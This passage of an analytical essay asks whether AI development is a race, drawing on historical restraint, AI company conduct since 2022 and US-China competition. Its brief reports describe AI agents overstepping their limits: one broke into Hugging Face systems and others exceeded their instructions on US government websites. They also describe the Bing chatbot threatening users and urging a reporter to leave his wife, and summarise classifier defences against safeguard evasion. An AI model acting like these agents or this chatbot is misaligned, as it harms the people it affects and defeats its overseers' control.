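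The Bulletin article argues that better intelligence could have delayed these missiles, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The delay might have been short, because the Soviet Union had tested one before the American rush began.

These episodes show that a government can feel forced to race when its rival is not racing, so its own account of the pressure is weak evidence that the pressure was real. They don't show that rivals are usually less dangerous than they seem. In 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would probably come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological programme for years.

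### Counting technologies that nobody built

The arms races of the twentieth century are much better known than the weapons that governments decided not to build, and Maas argues that this makes people too pessimistic about restraint. For example, if 100 rivalries ended in a race and 100 in restraint, but historians remembered 90 of the races and 10 of the others, a reader would think that restraint happened a tenth of the time rather than half.

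Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. They include bombs hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, radioactive "death dust", and a Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled. The list corrects the bias in what people remember, but without a comparable list of cases in which rivals raced, it can't show how common restraint is.

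The cases also had very different causes. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This is good evidence against technological determinism but weaker evidence about competition, because a misunderstanding that affects everyone gives nobody an advantage. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the limits of batteries seem at least as likely a reason. Many abandoned projects were expensive or unpromising. Maas replies that people assume this too readily, and would say that almost any abandoned technology could never have worked.

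The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

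According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented most of the research that would show whether spraying is safe. Two years after the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

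AI Impacts considers the biggest weakness of these cases to be that nobody knows who could have captured the value. If one country cools the planet, its rivals benefit too. A drug company did not lose customers by choosing not to infect volunteers deliberately, because regulators and ethics boards held back its competitors as well. The cases show that social norms and regulators can stop something very valuable to society, but they are weaker evidence that a competitor will give up an advantage its rival could take.

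In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander questions whether being first is usually worth much. He points out that nobody won a lasting advantage from electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors became rich, but every developed country now has all three and the balance of power did not change. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI would be like them only if it suddenly began to improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. In that case, he argues, its developers would have no time to correct its mistakes, so winning would probably be a disaster.

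If he is right, rivals lose less by waiting than they fear. But his examples are countries, which can usually survive being twenty years late with a technology. A company that is two years late may go bankrupt before it catches up, even if its country loses nothing.

A determinist can also argue that the advantage must have been small in any case of restraint, or nobody would have given it up. As with Dafoe's theory, a fair test needs an independent measure of the advantage, such as how large people believed it was before they decided. The bomb is the hardest case to explain away by that standard, since many governments considered it very valuable and still stopped pursuing it.

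### Which cases resemble AI?

| Technology | Commercial value | Who could build it? | How could others detect cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Uncertain but growing | A few laboratories | Rumours and published results |
| Gene-edited babies | Small so far | Many clinics | Usually only if someone talked |
| CFCs | Large, but so was that of substitutes | Chemical companies in many countries | Measurements of the air |
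| Battleships | None | Five main navies | Watching shipyards |
| Biological weapons | None | Many states | Hardly at all before 1989 |
| Nuclear weapons | None, though reactors have some | A few dozen states | Inspections, satellites and seismographs |
| The most capable AI | Very large | A few developers, with others close behind | Data centres are visible, but what they run is not |

The insulin race probably most resembles the mood of AI development, because scientists who took the risks seriously were competing for a prize whose size they could only guess. But it differed in scale, and one public agency paid for most of the work. CFCs come closest in commercial value, but no AI company has a safer substitute that would earn it as much. Nuclear weapons come closest in military importance and in their need for large, specialised facilities.

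AI also lacks some of the features that made restraint easier. Maas observes that governments have tended to abandon technologies that needed many years of work, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profit along the way. An AI developer can sell each model while it works on the next, so stopping means giving up income immediately.

The standard of success may also have to be higher for AI. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and people reasonably call that a success. AI Impacts points out that the same degree of restraint would not be enough if a single AI system could endanger the whole world.

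It is unclear whether limits on AI could be verified. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that monitoring AI chips is feasible largely because so few places can make them, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons than biological weapons in this respect. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. If developers learn to build such models with far fewer chips, or with untracked ones, inspectors would face the verification problem that the Biological Weapons Convention never solved.

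## What have AI developers done under competition since 2022?

If the race premise is right, AI companies will respond to rivals by releasing models earlier, testing them for less time and weakening their promises. Someone who rejects the premise should expect at least some companies to hold back even when this puts them at a real disadvantage, and to keep holding back after rivals have gone ahead. Restraint that doesn't disadvantage a company is compatible with both views, and so is haste that the company would have shown without rivals, since a monopolist also wants income.

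Companies' own accounts of their motives are weak evidence, because a manager can cut a test short and blame competitors, or hold back an unfinished product and call it caution. Internal messages from before a decision and comparisons between companies that faced the same rivals are more useful.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Google executives told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot made things up, CNBC reported. Google may also have waited because a chatbot that answers questions directly could take business from its search advertisements. Two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 after Google declined to release their chatbot. According to the Wall Street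 Journal, Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought Shazeer back.

Google set aside its caution about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, announcing its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

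That April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise of the New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released Bard anyway and called it an experiment. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to offer a product often wins in the long run. The email is unusually good evidence for the race premise because Schillace was trying to persuade colleagues rather than excuse a decision to the public.

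Haste caused problems for both Google and Microsoft, but neither withdrew its chatbot. An advertisement for Google's Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and urged a reporter to leave his wife, so ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

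OpenAI had been in a hurry too. According to Kevin Roose of the New York Times, its executives feared that another company would release a chatbot before OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was ready. They told staff to update an older model instead, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. At the time, Google and Anthropic had chatbots they had chosen not to release.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI gave some outside testers about six months with GPT-4. By April 2025 it was giving some testers of its o3 model less than a week, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times. One person who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had fitted the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI launched the model one day before Google's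 annual developer conference.

OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had made testing more efficient. The Decoder describes OpenAI's newer procedures as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, especially for a model that differs little from the previous one. But a problem that takes people two months to find is easy to miss in a week, unless the automated tests happen to cover it.

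Several companies also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety policy, and in July it released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing a safety report. Google and xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they managed severe risks.

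Competition probably contributed to these delays, but it is very unlikely to have made them unavoidable. A safety report takes some staff time, and Google could have written one while it prepared the launch. Anthropic faced the same rivals with far less money than Google, and it published a report of more than 100 pages with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

OpenAI also broke a promise about research. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. A company without rivals might also have broken this promise, since its product teams would still have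 wanted the chips.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

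There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, they will use that one, and strict safeguards on another model may protect hardly anyone. The fourth condition limits how far standards can fall, because OpenAI's safeguards must not be weaker than those of the rival that set off the change, but it still allows a large drop. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60 per cent of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent. OpenAI could lower its figure to 65 per cent, still above the rival's, if it judged that this added little to the overall risk. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, while losing customers to the rival.

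Critics also objected to a change that had less to do with rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation but had made them voluntary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that the new framework is a weak commitment in any case because it is vague about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

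Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed more. When the policy began in September 2023, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it weakened that promise across four versions.

| Version | When would Anthropic pause? | What if a rival was careless? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | If safety measures fell behind capabilities | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
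| 2.0, October 2024 | If it lacked adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if the rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it was clearly ahead, or if all its leading rivals were demonstrably safe | It makes no promise to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but it may also consider pausing in other cases | It makes no promise to pause |

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant yet. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action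 problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what rivals might do, before any of them had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection describes this well, since the company adapted to a defeat it expected but had not suffered. Anthropic had also found it hard to specify in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous and which safeguards such a model would need, and this contributed to its decision.

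The remaining promises apply to models Anthropic calls "highly capable", which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or would help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that its own is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it will match them, and delay if necessary.

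This resembles sensible play in a stag hunt, but trust is harder with more players. If Anthropic had four rivals and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be about 66 per cent. The policy contains no promise to pause if rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the situation the race premise concerns.

The new version also imposes duties that do not depend on what rivals do. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it published one in August 2026. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was giving up on hard commitments, but he thought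 it better to admit this than to break them later.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. With this, three of the leading developers had made some of their promises conditional within about a year. This is strong evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what they do, because a company that refuses to promise a pause can still pause.

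### Models that companies held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It later wrote, in an essay on its views about AI safety, that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic may have given up more by holding back than any other AI developer has. It lost a chance to be first, and by one estimate ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because investors had given it $580 million that spring.

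Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, after a rival had released its own model, and explained that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. By then, holding Claude back would have hurt the company more and achieved less. This is evidence against the claim that competition always makes a company release what it has. But it also shows how little one company's restraint can accomplish, since Anthropic's decision to wait did not stop OpenAI from starting the rush a few months later.

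OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, about seven months after it finished training the model. It used the time to have more than 50 outside experts look for dangers and to train the model to refuse harmful requests. By its own measurements, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI also asked forecasters whether the launch would speed up the race. It went ahead without further delay, although they predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race down, as would less publicity.

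Part of the seven months was spent on ordinary product development, because a model straight out of training is hard to use. Some people were also already using GPT-4 during those months. OpenAI's partner Microsoft was running its new Bing on the model in February 2023. Microsoft had also tested an early version on some Bing users in India in 2022, before the companies' joint safety board had approved the test. Microsoft at first denied this when the New York Times asked, then confirmed it.

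Safeguards against biological weapons have lasted longer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon, so it added separate AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. In an earlier test by Anthropic's researchers, classifiers of this kind cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent but needed 23.7 per cent more computing power, an increase the researchers later reduced. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever other companies do. OpenAI introduced its own safeguards against biological misuse with a new product in July 2025.

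This is probably the clearest case of companies accepting a cost and continuing to pay it. Commercial interest explains some of it, since a company whose chatbot helped cause an epidemic might not survive the scandal. But proponents of the race premise expect competition to overwhelm even the fear of a disaster, and here it has not.

Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April 2026 it gave the first one only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their systems. In November it released its latest model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic loses some customers by doing this, but it can still sell the underlying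 model to everyone else. The arrangement may be profitable if banks and software companies pay well for early access to a tool that attackers lack.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some measurable performance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. Few ordinary customers choose a model for its skill at hacking, and 81 per cent is still a high score. But Moonshot lets anyone download its models and cannot add safeguards to copies already in use, so what it leaves out of the training data matters more. Another company could retrain the model on the missing material, at some expense.

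On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. This was responsible, but they probably gave up little by doing it. Security researchers usually keep a flaw quiet until people have had time to fix it, and both companies rely on the same cryptography as everyone else. Withholding a method also doesn't slow down work on the next model. The two rivals made similar discoveries at about the same time, which suggests that neither could have prevented the danger by not looking for it.

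### Pausing and then resuming

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July an AI agent it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped testing models for two weeks and invested more in AI systems that monitor agents. Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

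The second pause followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that in one case agents collected already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after eleven days. Condon's account implies that the pause began on 25 September, which would make it shorter.

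No regulator ordered these pauses, and they interrupted valuable work. They show that a leading developer can stop briefly without losing its position. But OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and new laws. It was also reacting to accidents, as Boeing's regulators were. The new safeguards may put OpenAI at a more lasting disadvantage. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI no longer lets its most advanced models use the internet during training.

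Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no accident had prompted it. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that this moved the start from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, or how well they follow people's intentions and values. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work.

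Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that a six-week delay is very substantial when leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, the delay would cut it in half. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and expects to make up some of the time.

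*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that shareholders force every chief executive to hurry. Some of the work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since a thief who copied its best model would take its most valuable product. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Days before it went public in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

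Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to help improve later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more cautious he thinks a company can be when its rivals must be cautious too.

In November Anthropic delayed its next model alone, although it had said in February that it could not commit to pausing alone. These positions are compatible because a company that has made no promise can still slow down when it has money to spare and rivals are not too close, whereas a promise might force it to slow down when doing so would be ruinous. But without a promise, its restraint is least reliable when competition is most intense.

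Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

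### The people who left

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

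David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there. He had led the writing of the safety reports for twelve launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI's method is to release a product, look for problems and then improve the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's claim that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He also wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

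The two men explained the danger somewhat differently. Coxon described two companies behaving the same way, as a structural theory would predict. Robinson blamed a broken culture, which suggests that better managers could do more even under the same competition. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power stations. But that comparison partly supports the structural view, because most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies when they tightened their standards.

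The resignations are evidence that insiders with detailed knowledge thought their employers were going too fast. They don't show how many colleagues disagreed, because employees who were satisfied with their company's approach to safety had no reason to resign over it.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Whether leaving helps depends on who replaces the people who leave. If a company can hire equally skilled people who worry less, its work will continue at the same speed with less care. Departures would then leave the company with less cautious staff, much as competition may weed out cautious firms. But if skilled researchers are scarce, a company that keeps losing them will slow down or have to change its practices to keep the rest.

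Amodei's account of recruitment implies that employees can influence how AI companies approach safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. This is part of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers raises safety standards. If he is right, researchers who left Anthropic over safety could influence it in the same way. Against the view that nobody should work at a company like Anthropic, he argues that a careful developer reduces the overall risk by setting an example, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

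### Same rivals, different choices

In the autumn of 2022, at least three companies had a capable chatbot. OpenAI released one, while Google and Anthropic held theirs back. This difference would be hard to explain if competition determined what each company did. But within four months, all three were offering a chatbot to the public. The companies' different attitudes affected who went first and when, but OpenAI's release determined when the other two stopped waiting.

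Companies have differed for longer in how openly and carefully they release models. xAI published its report on Grok 4 six weeks late in the same summer that Anthropic added costly safeguards to Claude, and neither choice drove the company out of business. Customers apparently did not care enough about safety reports to punish xAI, and the safeguards were not expensive enough to ruin Anthropic. Competition seems to leave companies room to make decisions of this size either way.

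Anthropic's growth is a problem for the claim that competition eliminates careful firms. It was late to release a chatbot and has spent heavily on safety research, yet it went public in 2026 as one of the most successful AI companies in the world. Its defenders can say that caution helped because businesses want reliable products, while its critics can say that it succeeded by racing. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy pushes others to compete on capability as well as safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others by example, though less powerfully.

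AI developers have strengthened some safety standards and weakened others. After Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within nine months, and all three later made some of their promises depend on what others did. Most of the improvements were steps a company could take without losing much even if no competitor followed, such as publishing a policy or blocking questions about biological weapons. The promises that companies withdrew or qualified would have required them to stop while competitors continued. Since the release of GPT-4, the longest halts announced by leading developers have lasted weeks, and no leading developer has given up building more capable models.

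## Is there an AI race between the United States and China?

When Amodei explained how much Anthropic's six-week delay would hurt, he compared the company with its American rivals. American politicians who oppose slowing down more often name China as the rival. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Vance and others who give similar warnings, and argue that the contest with China isn't a race and that racing isn't worthwhile.

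People use the word "race" for at least four contests between the two countries: to have the most capable AI model, to build superintelligence, to put AI to military use, and to spread AI through the economy. A race in the full sense needs two sides that are both trying to win, a finish line, and a prize that only one side can win. An Olympic sprint final meets these conditions, but two neighbouring farmers who each want a bigger harvest are not in a race in this sense, even if they watch each other closely, because both can get one.

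### How far apart are the best models?

Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make many of their models *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Researchers therefore often estimate the gap between the countries by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

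The result depends on the measurement date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. The same method would have given 52 days on 23 October, when customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, about two weeks later.

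Other tests show a wider gap. An index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests, shows open-weight models four months behind on average since January 2026. At hacking, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is where closed models were six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

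These figures exclude models that companies have built but not released, and some Chinese models are closed too. The public evidence suggests that China is between two and ten months behind, depending on the task and the date. The gap is small enough that the United States could lose its lead during a long pause. But the contest has no finish line. A developer with the best model in September may have the second-best in November, and its customers can switch.

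### Who has the chips?

The gap in computing power is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs and used the units' cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there.

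The central estimate is that the Huawei site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Researchers use the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, as a common unit of computing power. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for the Huawei site and about eight times as much as the highest.

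China's disadvantage begins with chip manufacturing. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 and that its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because US export controls keep China from getting the machines that make the densest chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

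China is much closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap. The extra power would matter most if Chinese companies could get enough chips to use it.

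Many Chinese companies rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, estimates that China can remotely use foreign computing power equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s would be about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

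The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, moved to restrict this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS believes that companies have diverted chips to China through them.

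The controls are good evidence that the United States is competing with China, since a government that cared only about its own progress would have no reason to stop its companies from selling to willing customers. They also make the contest closer to zero-sum. It is less clear how much they have achieved. Chinese developers are years behind in chips but only months behind in models, so a large advantage in computing power has produced a fairly small lead. Supporters can answer that the lead would have disappeared without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping them, and estimates that even on very generous assumptions Huawei's output will fall relative to Nvidia's, from 4 per cent in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027.

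### Do Chinese developers depend on American models?

One explanation for the small gap between American and Chinese models is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic had earlier reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

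The NSA, FBI and CISA accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to companies using it to copy restricted capabilities. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also inferred from the scale of the activity that it was a critical part of China's industrial policy. The scale shows that companies found distillation useful, but it is weaker evidence that the government planned it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) supports the broader claim with more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

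Chinese officials and companies dispute the accusation. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Moonshot says the improvement in its earlier Kimi K3 model came mainly from its own design. She Zongming's column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), which asks whether the newer model saved face for Chinese AI, points out that Moonshot improved Kimi again after American companies had strengthened their defences. This counts against the view that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation. But Moonshot could have collected data before the defences improved, and a company can design an original model and still train it on answers from another company's model.

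Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued in a memo that abilities gained through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it (quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). If so, an American pause would be less risky than it sounds. A Chinese company that depends heavily on copying American models would have less to copy if American companies stopped improving them. It could still make progress with its own research, but more slowly. Politicians who attribute much of China's success to distillation therefore have a weaker case for expecting China to race ahead during a pause.

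### What do the two governments want?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes "a race to achieve global dominance". It says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan clearly describes a rivalry, but those benefits could come from having good models, selling chips or getting many people to use American AI.

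China's State Council also called, in its 2017 AI plan, for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about the use of AI, and sets targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China should be self-reliant in AI and focus strongly on applications, and he also warned of unprecedented risks.

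Neither government has clearly committed to building superintelligence first. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice. The words officials use can also mislead. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips", meaning the advanced AI chips that companies already buy.

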